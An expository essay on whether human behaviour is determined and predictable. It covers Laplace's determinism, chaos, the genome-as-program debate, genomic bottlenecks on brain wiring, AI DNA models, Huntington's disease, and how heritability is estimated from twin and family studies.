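# Genes, determinism and free will: how far can human behaviour be predicted?

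## What is the difference between being determined and being predictable?

A reductive model explains a whole through the properties and laws of its parts. For human behaviour, this means explaining what a person does through genes, nerve cells or, at the lowest level, physics. Such models have long made people worry that earlier events settle a person's life before the person has lived it, and that somebody with enough data could predict that life. Both worries feed into the old argument about free will, and people on every side of it tend to conflate them.

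Charles Darwin's marriage is a useful example because his notes on the decision survive. He proposed to his cousin Emma Wedgwood on 11 November 1838, aged 29, and she accepted. The Darwin Correspondence Project, which edits his letters, has published two pencilled notes from the preceding months in which he weighed up marrying. He listed children, a companion in old age and someone to look after the house as reasons to marry, and the loss of time, less money for books and the duty of visiting relatives as reasons not to. The list in favour ends "Marry-Mary-Marry Q.E.D."

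Suppose someone had known everything relevant about Darwin that summer. Could that person have foretold the proposal? Anyone who answers yes may have any of these claims in mind:

- Earlier causes fixed the choice.
- Darwin's genes fixed the choice.
- Somebody could have predicted the choice.

If genes fixed a choice, then earlier causes fixed it, because genes are earlier causes. But earlier causes could fix a choice even if genes alone did not, and the two claims are supported by different kinds of evidence.

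### Fixed by earlier causes

Determinism is the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes every later state. The philosopher of physics John Earman (2006), in *Aspects of Determinism in Modern Physics*, gives an exact version. Let a history H be a complete record of the values of the basic physical quantities at every moment, and let H(t) be the state of the world at time t in that history. The world is deterministic if, for any two histories H₁ and H₂ that obey the laws,

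H₁(t) = H₂(t) for some t implies H₁(t) = H₂(t) for all t.

In a deterministic world, the laws and the complete state of the world at one time allow only one future. If our world is deterministic, any world that obeyed the same laws and matched ours completely on 15 July 1838 would also contain a proposal on 11 November.

If nothing travels faster than light, a state that fixes an event a month ahead has to include everything within one light-month of it. Carl Hoefer, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, imagines a woman who stays outside to admire a bright star. A month earlier, the light that caught her eye was still far outside the solar system, so the state of the solar system at that date did not fix her decision. To fix an event on 11 November, the state on 15 July would have to include everything within about three trillion kilometres, the distance light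 travels in those 119 days.

The best-known picture of determinism comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814; English translation 1902). He imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it at one instant, and could analyse all these data. For this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would see the future as clearly as the past. Laplace applied this to people too, holding that even the freest will cannot act without a motive that determines it.

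Laplace's imagined intelligence illustrates the idea that present facts and the laws of nature leave only one future open. That idea could be true even if no such being existed and nobody ever did the calculation. Laplace did not promise that people could make such predictions, and wrote that the human mind will always remain "infinitely removed" from this intelligence. He put the passage near the start of a book on probability, which he thought depended partly on our ignorance and partly on our knowledge.

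Alexander Maar (2019), in *Kinds of Determinism in Science*, faults Laplace for moving straight from a world with one possible future to a mind that can deduce it. The criticism seems fair, because a world can have only one possible future even if nobody exists to know it. On Maar's account, deducing that future requires sharp values for all the relevant quantities, knowledge of the laws, complete information about the state at one time and the ability to do the calculations. Hoefer goes further in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, writing that mathematical work since Laplace indicates that no intelligence inside a world like ours, even an infinite one, could have the computing power to predict that world's actual future.

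Determinism also differs from fatalism, the view that some events will happen whatever anyone does. Emma made a fatalistic joke about the engagement in a letter to an aunt, quoted in III Publishing (2026). Everybody had been making the match for them, she wrote, so they "could not have helped it if we had not liked it ourselves". Under determinism, Darwin's lists and Emma's affection were among the causes of the engagement, and with different causes it might not have happened.

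### Fixed by genes

An organism's genotype is its genetic make-up. Its phenotype is its observable traits, including behaviour. Genetic determinism is the claim that a person's genes fix their traits or behaviour whatever the environment.

Determinism does not support this claim, despite the shared word. It concerns the complete state of the world, and a genotype is a tiny part of that state. III Publishing asks whether Darwin would have married Emma if he had become a country parson, as his family intended, and had never sailed on the *Beagle*. The parson and the naturalist have the same genes, but their histories differ in many other ways. Earman's condition applies only to histories that match completely at some moment, so the parson could stay single without violating determinism.

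Darwin doubted free will without believing in anything like genetic determinism. In a private notebook that he began in July 1838, which Barrett (1974) transcribed in *Early writings of Charles Darwin*, he suggested that "hereditary constitution, example of others or teaching of others" determines every action. Nobody yet spoke of genes, and "hereditary constitution" is as near as he came. The other two causes he listed are the influence of other people. In a loose note of 6 September, *Every action whatever is the effect of a motive*, he added accidental circumstances, and gave the example of a man who hears the Bible for the first time and feels its full effect because "the wax was soft".

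Genes could also fix a trait in a world that is not deterministic. They come close to fixing a person's ABO blood group in any ordinary environment, and they would still do so if some events elsewhere happened by pure chance.

### Foretold by somebody

An event is predictable to a predictor with enough information and computing power to say in advance what will happen, so the same event can be predictable to one predictor and not to another. Laplace gives an example with three urns, one full of black balls and two full of white ones. Suppose urn C holds the black balls, so the colour of any ball drawn from it is already determined. Someone who knows only that one of the three urns holds black balls should give a probability of 1/3 to drawing a black ball from C. Someone who also knows that urn A holds white balls should say 1/2, and someone who knows that A and B both hold white balls can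 be certain of black.

The people around Darwin differed in the same way. He had decided at the end of July to "try my chance", as he later told the geologist Charles Lyell. His sister Caroline had married Emma's brother and lived near the Wedgwoods. Her letter of 11 November 1838 mentions a conversation the night before about "the chances & probabilities", apparently of the match, but the news still surprised her. Emma had thought that she and Charles might go on as friends for years. Both women were well informed, but their failure to predict the proposal is no evidence that it lacked causes. A correct guess from Caroline would not have shown that it was inevitable, either.

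When researchers predict an outcome for many people at once, they often score the result with R², the share of variation in the outcome that the prediction accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average).

If four people spent 8, 10, 12 and 14 years at school, the average is 11, and the squared differences from it add up to 20 (9 + 1 + 1 + 9). If a model predicts 10, 10, 12 and 12 years, its squared errors add up to 8 (4 + 0 + 0 + 4), so its R² is 1 − 8/20, or 0.6. A perfect prediction has an R² of 1, and guessing the average for everyone has an R² of 0.

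R² measures how much of the variation in an outcome a particular prediction accounts for in a particular group. An R² of 0.6 leaves 40 per cent of the variation unaccounted for, and we can't tell from that number alone whether the rest comes from unmeasured causes or from chance. A high R² also doesn't show that the predictor is a cause. The language parents speak predicts their child's language very well, but hardly anyone would conclude that the child's genes fixed it.

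### A determined ball and a random atom

Hoefer's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a deterministic system that cannot be predicted for long. A ball moves on an imaginary billiard table with a curved obstacle, no friction and perfectly elastic bounces. Newton's laws fix the ball's whole path from its starting position and direction. If the starting direction is changed very slightly, the straight cushions do little to widen the difference between the old and new paths, but each bounce off the obstacle amplifies it, and after several such bounces the two paths are wildly different. This is an example of chaos, deterministic behaviour in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Nobody can measure the starting direction perfectly, so any real forecast eventually fails, and from then on its R² is no better than 0.

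How random the ball looks depends on how often and how precisely its position is recorded. Noting every thirty seconds which quarter of the table it is in gives a sequence that looks like chance, while noting its position ten times a second on a grid of two-centimetre squares shows an orderly path. Earman allows that a process can be chancy at one level and rest on deterministic processes below, and therefore warns against inferring indeterminism from behaviour that looks random.

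The only candidates for fundamentally random systems come from quantum mechanics, the physics of matter at very small scales. In some interpretations, measurement makes a system "collapse" at random into one of several outcomes. Others, such as the many-worlds interpretation and David Bohm's theory of particles with definite positions, are deterministic. No experiment has settled which is right, so whether the world is deterministic is an open question.

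If the indeterministic reading is correct, nothing in the present state of the world fixes when a particular radium atom will decay, and even Laplace's intelligence could not predict the moment. But a millionth of a gram of radium produces about 37,000 decays a second. The count in any given second will usually fall within one per cent of that figure, because the chance variations of trillions of atoms largely cancel out.

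Chance variations cancel out over many events just as well when each event has a hidden cause. A coin toss is probably such a case, because experimenters who control the starting conditions precisely enough get the same result every time. Anyone without that control can only guess the result of a single toss, but 10,000 tosses of a fair coin will give between 4,900 and 5,100 heads about 95% of the time.

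Laplace found the same steadiness in human affairs. France recorded nearly six million births between 1817 and 1822. Few parents could have done better than guess the sex of their own child, yet the yearly share of boys stayed between about 51.5 and 51.7 per cent. He had also heard at the Paris post office that the number of letters discarded because of faulty addresses changed little from year to year. This is hearsay, but it is a good example because each of those letters was one person's mistake.

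John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic*, turned this into a general account of what a science of human conduct could achieve. Astronomers can predict an eclipse because they know all the causes that matter. They know the main causes of the tides, the pull of the sun and moon, but cannot fully work out the effects of the wind and the shape of the sea floor. Mill thought human conduct was like the tides. It has causes throughout, but everything that has ever happened to a person helps to form their character, and nobody can foresee all the circumstances they will meet. Even with a perfect theory of human nature, nobody could predict an individual's conduct with certainty, because "the data are never all given". He thought predictions about large groups would almost always come true, because individual peculiarities matter so little at that scale.

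Mill was too confident that the behaviour of groups can be predicted. Individual peculiarities cancel out when they are more or less independent of one another, as when people misaddress letters. But when people copy each other, as in a bank run or a craze, one person's quirk can spread, and the total may be as hard to predict as any single choice.

### Where free will comes in

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist in a deterministic world, and incompatibilism is the view that it cannot. Some incompatibilists think that determinism is true and so deny free will, while others think that people have free will and so deny determinism.

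In his notebook, Darwin went from the thought that heredity, example and teaching determine every action to the conclusion that there is "properly no free will", without asking whether determinism rules out free will. That step assumes incompatibilism. A compatibilist could accept everything Darwin wrote about the causes of action and still say that he proposed to Emma freely.

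## Is the genome a program or a configuration file for a person?

Biologists have compared the genome to software since 1961. The comparison makes people sound predictable, because anyone with a program, its input and a powerful enough computer can work out the output. If Darwin's genome had been a program for Darwin, someone with a copy of it might have predicted that he would propose to Emma, or at least that he was the sort of man who would list the arguments for and against marriage before proposing.

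A human genome is about 3.1 billion base pairs of DNA. Each base pair is one of four kinds, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. Some stretches of DNA are genes. A cell copies a gene into RNA, a related molecule, and usually uses the RNA as a template for building a protein. Proteins carry out most of a cell's functions, including copying genes.

People who compare the genome to software may mean that it is the program itself, with all the steps that turn an egg into an adult. Or they may make the more modest claim that it is like a configuration file, a list of settings for a program the cell already contains.

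### How "program" got into biology

*The "Genetic Program"* (Peluffo, 2015) traces the idea that the genome is a program to two articles. In one, published in June 1961, the French biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod reviewed their work on the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which makes the enzymes for digesting lactose only when lactose is present and glucose, a better food, is absent. A repressor protein blocks the genes for these enzymes until lactose disables it. Jacob and Monod ended by briefly speculating that similar switches might explain how cells with the same genome become different from one another in an embryo. They wrote that the genome contains blueprints for proteins and also "a co-ordinated program of protein synthesis and the means to control its execution".

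That November, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr wanted to describe animals' apparent pursuit of goals without invoking a mysterious vital force. He proposed that natural selection had programmed them. The DNA code of a fertilised egg, he wrote, "is the program for the behavior computer of this individual".

Neither article contains the phrase "genetic program". Peluffo reports the historian Michel Morange's suggestion that Jacob and Monod may have meant "program" in its older sense, a schedule of events like the steps before a rocket launch. Such a schedule describes the order in which genes switch on as an embryo grows. Calling the genome a computer program is a much bigger claim, because a computer program would also explain that order.

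Jacob went on to use the computer comparison freely, but he did not think it applied to a person's mind. When a television journalist asked him in 1979 whether our whole lives are written in our genes, he answered that the program ensures that two humans have a human child and not a dog or an elephant, and that genes fix eye colour and set limits on height. He denied that intellectual or mental qualities are programmed, and compared asking how much of them is nature and how much is nurture to asking the same about Romeo's love for Juliet. He also admitted that biologists had "simply no idea" what language the program was in.

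### Gene control as conditional logic

Eric Davidson, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, and his colleagues worked out part of that language by studying sea urchin embryos. Each gene has short stretches of DNA near it where particular proteins, called transcription factors, can bind and make the cell more or less likely to copy the gene. These binding sites come in clusters called control modules.

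*The regulatory genome and the computer* (Istrail, Ben-Tabou De-Leon and Davidson, 2007) describes these modules as logic gates. An AND module activates its gene only if two transcription factors are both present. An OR module activates it if either one is present. A NOT module turns its gene off when a repressor is present. Computers are built from the same three operations. An animal genome has several hundred thousand of these modules.

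The best-studied example is a gene called endo16, which is active in the gut of the sea urchin embryo. Istrail and Peter, in *How Does the Regulatory Genome Work?* (2019), go through the experiments. The gene's control region is 2,300 base pairs long and has seven modules, A to G, with more than 30 binding sites for 13 transcription factors. Davidson's team cut the region up, joined the pieces in different combinations, attached them to a marker gene and injected the result into embryos to see where and how strongly the marker came on. A simplified version of what they found looks like this:

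1. If a repressor binds at module E, at module F, or at C and D together, the gene is off.
2. Otherwise, if two particular sites in module A are both occupied, double the signal from module B.
3. If three other sites in module A are occupied, double the result again.

Module A therefore multiplies module B's signal by four. The repressor modules also depend on module A. They had no effect when the team left it out, so nobody could have found the rule by adding up what each module does alone. Davidson and his colleagues Yuh and Bolouri wrote the logic in if-then-else form, as a programmer would, and *Beyond the Gene* reproduces their diagram.

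Some genes make transcription factors, so one module's output can be another's input, and these connections form a gene regulatory network. A network can do things that a single gene cannot. In sea urchins, for example, a signal from outside the cell switches on a gene called gcm. The gcm protein switches on a second gene, gatae, and the gatae protein switches on a third, six1/2. The gcm and six1/2 proteins together then keep gcm switched on, which completes a loop. In Istrail and Peter's simplified model, each step takes an hour. If the signal lasts for four hours, the loop has time to form, and the three genes stay on after the signal has gone. If it lasts for one hour, they all go off again. The cell therefore ends up in one of two lasting states, depending on how long the signal lasted hours earlier.

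Davidson's group scaled this up to about 50 regulators that control how the gut and skeleton cells form during the first 30 hours of development. They gave each gene an on-off rule and assumed that almost every interaction takes three hours. The computed pattern matched the real embryo for almost all the genes. *Self-Organization and Genomic Causality in Models of Morphogenesis*, a review of the field, calls this the most successful causal account of early development in any complex organism.

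So at least part of a genome works like conditional code. But the model takes some things from outside the genome. It starts with transcription factors that the mother put into the egg, which the modellers switched on for the first few hours. Davidson's group worked out the rules by disabling the regulators one at a time in living embryos and watching which other genes changed, rather than by reading DNA. The model outputs a table of which genes are on, where and when, so it doesn't include the shape of the gut, let alone anything the sea urchin later does.

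### Testing the configuration-file idea

A configuration file is a list of settings that a program reads, such as the language, the font size and the folder for saving documents. Each setting has a stable meaning, the program exists independently of the file, and the same file with the same input gives the same output. We can check whether each of these properties holds for a genome.

Settings in a genome have stable meanings at the lowest level. Three bases in a gene specify one amino acid, the unit from which cells make proteins, and the code is nearly the same in all living things. Sickle cell disease comes from a change in one such group of three bases, which replaces one amino acid with another in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood.

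A gene's effects become less fixed the further they are from the protein it encodes. Cohen, Atlan and Efroni, in *Genetics as Explanation* (2009), use the sickle cell variant as an example. People with two copies have the disease, while people with one copy are essentially healthy and relatively resistant to malaria, which is an advantage only where there is malaria. Cohen and colleagues also describe a protein first identified as an enzyme and later found to be involved in DNA repair, cell death and the export of RNA from the nucleus. The cell can also cut and rejoin the RNA from perhaps a third of genes in different ways, so one gene can produce several proteins.

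Unlike lines and settings in a configuration file, genetic variants and traits such as height do not correspond one to one. Mitchell and Cheney (2024) note in *The Genomic Code* that most of the variation in natural populations comes from many genetic variants with tiny effects, and that most of those variants are associated with more than one trait. The effect of one variant can also depend on which others are present. Noble (2010) reports in *Biophysics and systems biology* that deleting a gene in yeast had no obvious effect in 80 per cent of cases, yet 97 per cent of deletions affected growth when the yeast was under stress. Tests without stress would have suggested that most of the genes did nothing.

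However, breeders can raise the average of one trait in a plant or animal without shifting the averages of all the other traits that the same variants affect. A combination of many variants can therefore behave much like a single setting, even though no individual variant does.

The program that reads the configuration file is harder to identify in biology than in computing. A word processor exists whether or not anyone has written a configuration file for it, but the cell that reads a genome depends on proteins that the genome encodes. Cohen and colleagues describe this as a loop, in which cells need proteins to use genes and need genes to make those proteins.

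For each person, the loop starts in an egg that contains the mother's proteins, and the DNA arrives packaged with some binding sites open and others closed. Cohen and colleagues point to Dolly the sheep, whom scientists cloned by moving the nucleus of an udder cell into an egg. Genes for milk had been active in the udder, but in the egg the same DNA gave rise to a whole sheep.

In China, Zuo-Yan Zhu and colleagues put nuclei from carp into goldfish eggs. Science News reported in *Cytoplasm affects embryonic development* that normal carp have 33 to 36 vertebrae, but the cloned fish had 26 to 28, the same as goldfish. The carp nucleus therefore did not contain everything that fixed the number of vertebrae. The difference may still have come from genes, because the goldfish egg also brought its own mitochondria, which carry a little DNA. Noble adds that nearly all attempts to clone across species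 fail before adulthood. He argues that if every program needs its own special computer, calling the genome a program loses much of its attraction.

A defender of the software analogy has a reasonable answer to some of this. Mitchell and Cheney point out that the mother's genes directed the production of the egg's proteins and the packaging of its DNA, so part of what the egg contributes comes from her genome. A program can also depend on an earlier version of itself and still be software. Programmers often write a compiler, the tool that turns source code into something a machine can run, in the language it compiles, and they need an older working copy to compile the new one. But the source code is useless without a working copy, just as the genome is useless without a cell. Not everything in the cell goes back to DNA, either. Noble mentions the fats in cell membranes, which have no DNA template,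 and an organism inherits its first membranes with the egg.

A computer gives the same output each time it runs the same file, but a cell can't do this with its genome. Molecules in a cell move at random, and whether the cell copies a particular gene at a given moment is a matter of probability. Genetically identical animals raised in near-identical conditions still turn out different. In *DNA, Differential Methods and the Böhm-Out Technique*, Longo and Tendero regard this as a deep objection to the program metaphor. They argue that perfect repetition is at the core of computing, because a program does exactly the same thing every time it runs on any compatible machine.

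I think chance is a stronger objection to calling the genome a configuration file than to calling it a program. Many programs use random numbers, and Longo and Tendero allow that a "randomized" program might fit, though they consider it a very different notion. The chance need not be fundamental. Even if every molecule in a cell followed deterministic laws, no two eggs would start with their molecules in the same places, so the input would always differ.

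### What the analogy is good for

The configuration-file idea works much better for explaining differences between people. Any two human genomes are the same at all but roughly one base pair in a thousand, and human eggs are built alike. When two people share nearly all the machinery, a difference in their DNA can act much like a different setting, as it clearly does in sickle cell disease. Polygenic scores, which predict a trait by adding up the small estimated effects of many variants, also rely on the assumption that DNA differences act like settings.

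A setting has an effect only because of the program that uses it. The line "font size = 14" makes text larger, but it doesn't explain how text gets onto a screen. Similarly, a genetic variant may make someone slightly taller without containing any information about how to grow a skeleton.

Longo and Tendero point out that geneticists usually change a gene and see what changes in the organism. This shows that the gene makes a difference to the trait, but not that it contains a program for the trait. They mention that a change of pressure at a certain moment in an embryo's development can produce malformations like those caused by moving a gene, yet nobody concludes that the pressure contains the embryo's instructions. They accept that a few rare genetic diseases may involve a direct path from gene to trait, but doubt that such cases are a good model for the rest.

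This argument seems right to me. The fact that changing a gene changes a trait doesn't show that the genome is a program for that trait. The genome might still be a program for some other reason, and Davidson's logic gates are a different sort of reason to think so.

### Could the genome contain the wiring of a brain?

Behaviour depends on the brain, so the natural next question is whether a genome is big enough to contain a plan of one. Each base pair is one of four kinds, so it can store two bits:

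3.1 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits

That is about 775 megabytes. (People have two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but they are so similar that the second adds little.)

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between them. One way to record the wiring is to go through the neurons one by one and list the target of each synapse. Picking out one neuron from 86 billion takes log₂(86 × 10⁹) bits, or about 36.3, so the list needs:

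10¹⁴ synapses × 36.3 bits ≈ 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits

The list of each neuron's targets is some 600,000 times too big for the genome. More efficient encoding doesn't help much. For example, the order of a neuron's targets doesn't matter, but a code that left it out would shorten the list by only about a quarter. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024) uses rounder numbers and finds a similar gap, about six orders of magnitude. The comparison also understates the gap, because it treats every base pair as available for wiring the brain.

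So the genome can't list the brain's wiring and must supply rules for growing it, such as a rule that neurons of one type connect to nearby neurons of another type. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) call this constraint a "genomic bottleneck" in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. Many animals have elaborate abilities at birth, so the rules behind those abilities must fit within the genome in every generation.

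The genome's small size doesn't show that it leaves most of the brain's wiring undetermined, because a short program can have a very long output. A few lines of code can print the first billion digits of pi, with every digit fixed by the code. In principle, rules in the genome could fix every synapse in the same way, given the egg and its surroundings.

The count does show that the genome can't produce every possible wiring. There are at most 2 to the power of 6.2 billion different genomes of this length. The number of possible wirings is vastly larger, so for a given egg and surroundings, most of them can't result from any genome. We have to study real brains to find out whether their wiring comes entirely from compact rules or whether experience and chance fill in the details. One way is to look at genetically identical animals.

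### What kind of program?

Brett Calcott, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, thinks the critics have the wrong kind of program in mind. In *A Roomful of Robovacs* (2020), he distinguishes batch programs from interactive ones. A batch program takes some input, works through a fixed series of steps, and stops when it has an answer. An interactive program, such as a word processor, responds to events in whatever order the user decides.

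Comparing the genome to a word processor answers several of the usual objections to calling it a program. Ronald Planer objected that the genetic program has no beginning, middle or end, but Calcott replies that a word processor has no middle either. Fred Nijhout thought that a program must contain information about the order of events, but a word processor doesn't contain that. Nor does such a program need a human user. A robot vacuum cleaner senses a wall, turns, and so meets a new part of the room, which triggers its next move. Its code doesn't specify its path around the house.

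Calcott then imagines several of these robots in one room, each running the same code and responding to the others. He thinks a growing embryo is like this, because almost every cell has a copy of the same DNA and each cell's surroundings consist largely of other cells. Changing the code would change what the group does, so it makes sense to say that the program controls features of development. But he doesn't think the program alone is enough to "compute the embryo", because the result also depends on the physical setting and on how the copies interact.

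That concession brings him close to some of the people he is arguing with, and much of their disagreement is about which word to use. Cohen and colleagues require a program to be unambiguous and to contain all the information needed for its task. The genome meets neither requirement, so they prefer to call it a toolbox. Calcott describes an interactive program as a toolkit whose pieces are put together as it runs. Noble prefers "database". According to Peluffo, Evelyn Fox Keller, a historian and philosopher of biology, suggested that the cell could be the program and DNA part of its data. Keller (2015), in *Cognitive functions of metaphor in the natural sciences*, describes the genome as a sensitive system that reacts to signals from its surroundings.

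They mostly agree on prediction. Someone who had the robot's code but no map of the house could not draw the robot's path. They could still predict much of how it would behave when it met a wall, and they could rule out its climbing the stairs. A person's genome similarly supports predictions about what would happen under given conditions and what is impossible for a human body.

### The genome as a compressed model

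Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist who defends free will, and the computer scientist Nick Cheney want to replace the program metaphor with one from machine learning. They think a blueprint is a bad comparison for the genome because its parts correspond one to one with parts of the building, it doesn't explain how to build anything, and it leaves no room for variation. They consider "program" better, but think it still suggests explicit instructions and an outcome with every detail settled in advance.

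Their alternative is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it. If the data are pictures of horses, an encoder compresses each picture into a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation of the picture from that list. Training reduces the difference between the original and rebuilt pictures. Because the list is so short, the network can't store the pictures and has to capture what horses have in common. The numbers, known as latent variables, usually don't correspond to anything as simple as leg length. In a variational autoencoder, the encoder gives each latent variable a range of probable values instead of an exact number. The network picks values at random from these ranges, so it produces a slightly different horse each time.

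Mitchell and Cheney propose that the genome is like a short list of compressed information, with evolution as the encoder and development as the decoder. On this view, the genome limits what physical and chemical processes do, so that they usually produce a viable animal of the right species. It doesn't describe the organism or the steps for building it. Mitchell and Cheney connect this idea with a picture that the biologist Conrad Waddington published in 1957, which shows a developing cell as a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys, each representing a possible cell type. Underneath, ropes tied to pegs, which represent genes, pull the landscape into shape. Each peg pulls on many places, and many ropes pull on each place. Near the top, where the ground is almost flat, a small nudge can decide which valley the ball enters.

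The model helps explain several facts that are hard to explain if the genome is a configuration file. Many variants affect each trait, and each variant affects many traits, because the information is spread across the list. Identical genomes give slightly different animals because decoding involves chance. Most mutations do little harm because a decoder that works despite noise can also work despite small changes to the code. The model also suggests how breeders can change one trait at a time. In some networks that generate faces, an engineer can change a face's age or add glasses without altering anything else, although no single number in the code controls either feature.

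Mitchell and Cheney acknowledge that the analogy has limits. An artificial network is itself trained, whereas an animal only decodes an inherited code that evolution has already compressed. An embryo also has to build its own decoder as it develops, since each new type of cell uses different parts of the genome.

The paper's argument that the genome works like a variational autoencoder is conceptual, with no experiment of its own. Biologists already knew all the facts the model explains, so explaining them is weak evidence for it. The paper cites other researchers' use of variational autoencoders to analyse measurements from single cells, but a tool can be good at finding patterns in data without working the way the cell does. A more convincing test would be to build such a model from some of an organism's genetic data, use it to predict the effects of new mutations or crosses, and see whether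 it does better than geneticists' existing statistical methods.

### Simulating a person and reading a genome

Even so, development may well be a physical process that a big enough computer could simulate. Nothing that biologists have found in an embryo looks impossible to compute. But the simulation would need much more input than the genome, including the contents and layout of the egg, the chemistry of the womb, and the laws of physics. If some events in development really are random, it would also need random numbers, and each run would give a different person.

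Noble makes this point with models of the heart. Scientists have simulated heartbeats since the 1960s, and drug companies now use the simulations to study how drugs act. The logic of these simulations is not in the DNA alone, because they also include the structure of the cell and, in larger models, the shape of the whole organ. A successful simulation of a growing person would show that development is computable, but not that the genome alone specifies the result. Laplace's imagined intelligence made its predictions from the position of everything, which includes far more than a genome.

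But computers have become much better at predicting what a piece of DNA does. In 2019 Istrail and Peter wrote that nobody could tell regulatory DNA from other DNA by its sequence alone. Since then researchers have trained large neural networks on DNA. As of 2026 the best known include AlphaGenome and Evo 2.

AlphaGenome, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, takes a stretch of DNA up to a million base pairs long and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements along it. These include how much RNA cells make from each gene, where they cut and rejoin that RNA, and which proteins bind to the DNA. Researchers estimate a mutation's effect by comparing the model's predictions for the sequence with and without the mutation. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute and its partners, learned to predict the next base in a sequence from those before it, using about 9.3 trillion bases from across the tree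 of life. A mutation is more likely to be harmful if the model assigns the mutated sequence a much lower probability than the original. On variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, this approach separated harmful from harmless changes with over 90 per cent accuracy.

These are predictions about molecules and, in Evo 2's case, about whether a mutation is likely to do damage. AlphaGenome also learned from measurements on many types of human and mouse cells and tissues. It can predict what a mutation does in a liver cell because its training data included liver cells, which already contain what Mitchell and Cheney call the decoder. It doesn't work out how an egg gives rise to a liver.

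A million base pairs is also only about one part in 3,100 of a human genome. Predicting a person would mean combining the effects of millions of variants, following them through trillions of cells, and accounting for the womb, childhood and everything else that happens to someone. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaGenome, it said that it had not designed or tested the model for making predictions from personal genomes, and that complex traits and diseases often depend on development and environment, which the model does not cover.

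## How much can a genome tell you about one person?

For a few conditions, a doctor can largely predict from one stretch of DNA whether a person will fall ill. A fault in a single gene causes Huntington's disease, which slowly destroys nerve cells in the brain, usually from middle age. The three bases CAG repeat near the start of that gene, and most people have fewer than 27 repeats. Anyone with 40 or more repeats in either copy of the gene will almost certainly develop the disease if they live long enough, whatever their upbringing, diet or job. Of the people with 36 to 39 repeats, some fall ill and others never do.

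Huntington's disease is among the human traits closest to being genetically determined, but the gene doesn't fix exactly when symptoms begin. People with more CAG repeats in the gene develop symptoms earlier on average, yet two people with the same count can fall ill twenty years apart. A 25-year-old who tests positive knows roughly what will happen, but not whether it will start at 40 or at 60.

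Schooling, height and personality are at the other extreme. In *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families*, Okbay, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared the DNA of about three million people with their years of education. They found 3,952 separate places in the genome where a common variant is associated with slightly more or less schooling. Each copy of a typical variant is associated with a difference of 1.4 weeks. Even for the stronger ones the difference is only three or four weeks, so no single variant can be used to predict whether someone went to university.

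A prediction therefore has to add up many small effects. Its maximum accuracy depends on how much of the variation between people is associated with differences in their DNA.

### What heritability measures

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, in one population and environment, that goes with genetic differences. Statisticians measure variation as variance, the average squared difference from the mean, so heritability is a ratio of two variances:

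h² = variance that goes with genetic differences / total variance

Suppose scores on a test have a standard deviation of 15, so the total variance is 15², or 225. If genetic differences account for 90 of that, the heritability is 90/225, or 0.4.

Heritability describes variance within a population, so a single person doesn't have one. A heritability of 0.7 for height means roughly that the variance in height would fall by 70 per cent if everyone in that population had the same genes. It doesn't mean that genes supplied 126 of somebody's 180 centimetres.

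The online essay *Heritability* gives the number of arms people have as an example of a trait that genes cause but that has low heritability. Genes are the reason humans grow two arms, but most of the few people with a different number have had accidents. Divorce is heritable, although no gene contains anything about marriage, because genes affect personality and looks, which affect how marriages go.

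The words "goes with" in the definition matter. The essay repeats an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks, who imagined a society that starves and bullies red-haired children. In that society, genes for red hair would go with low test scores, and so would look like genes for intelligence.

In *Missing Heritability Revisited*, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer complains that people repeat this point about populations, then forget it and keep arguing about the true heritability of intelligence. There is no single figure to find, because both variances depend on the time and place.

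### Estimating it from twins, strangers and families

The classic method compares identical twins, who have almost exactly the same DNA, with fraternal twins, who on average share half of the DNA that varies between people. It divides the variance into A, the added-up effects of genes, C, whatever else makes children in the same family alike, and E, the nonshared environment, which makes them differ. The expected correlations between twins are then:

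- identical twins: A + C
- fraternal twins: ½A + C

Doubling the difference between the identical-twin and fraternal-twin correlations gives A, the heritability. If those correlations are 0.75 and 0.45, A is 2 × (0.75 − 0.45), or 0.6. C, the contribution of shared environment, is 0.15, and E, the remainder, is 0.25.

The calculation is simple but rests on strong assumptions. One is that identical twins aren't treated more alike than fraternal twins just because they are identical. If they are, the estimate is too high. Some researchers have tested this by studying twins whose parents were wrong about which kind they had, and *Heritability* quotes Turkheimer's judgement that these tests make the assumption look reasonable, though not certain.

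Twin studies also assume that people choose partners at random, but educated people tend to marry each other. Their fraternal twins then share more than half of the relevant genetic variants and resemble each other more, which makes the heritability estimate too low.

The method also assumes that the effects of genes and home simply add up. Sasha Gusev, a geneticist and leading critic of twin studies, gives a counterexample in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*: a peanut allergy that develops only in children who have a certain mutation and grow up in a home where small children never eat nuts. Identical twins share their genes and home, so they always match. If the mutation is rare, a fraternal twin of an allergic child carries it about half the time, so the correlation between fraternal twins is about half as large. The formula then gives a heritability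 of 100 per cent, although a change of diet would prevent every case.

Pedigree studies extend the comparison to cousins and other relatives. They have a similar weakness, because close relatives tend to share more of their surroundings as well as more DNA.

Whole-genome methods instead compare unrelated people in a country, some pairs of whom share slightly more DNA than others. With data on hundreds of thousands of people, researchers can test whether the pairs with more similar DNA also have slightly more similar traits, without knowing which variants matter. But they have to assume that people with more similar DNA don't also have more similar environments. That assumption can be wrong when people whose families come from the same district share both ancestors and schools.

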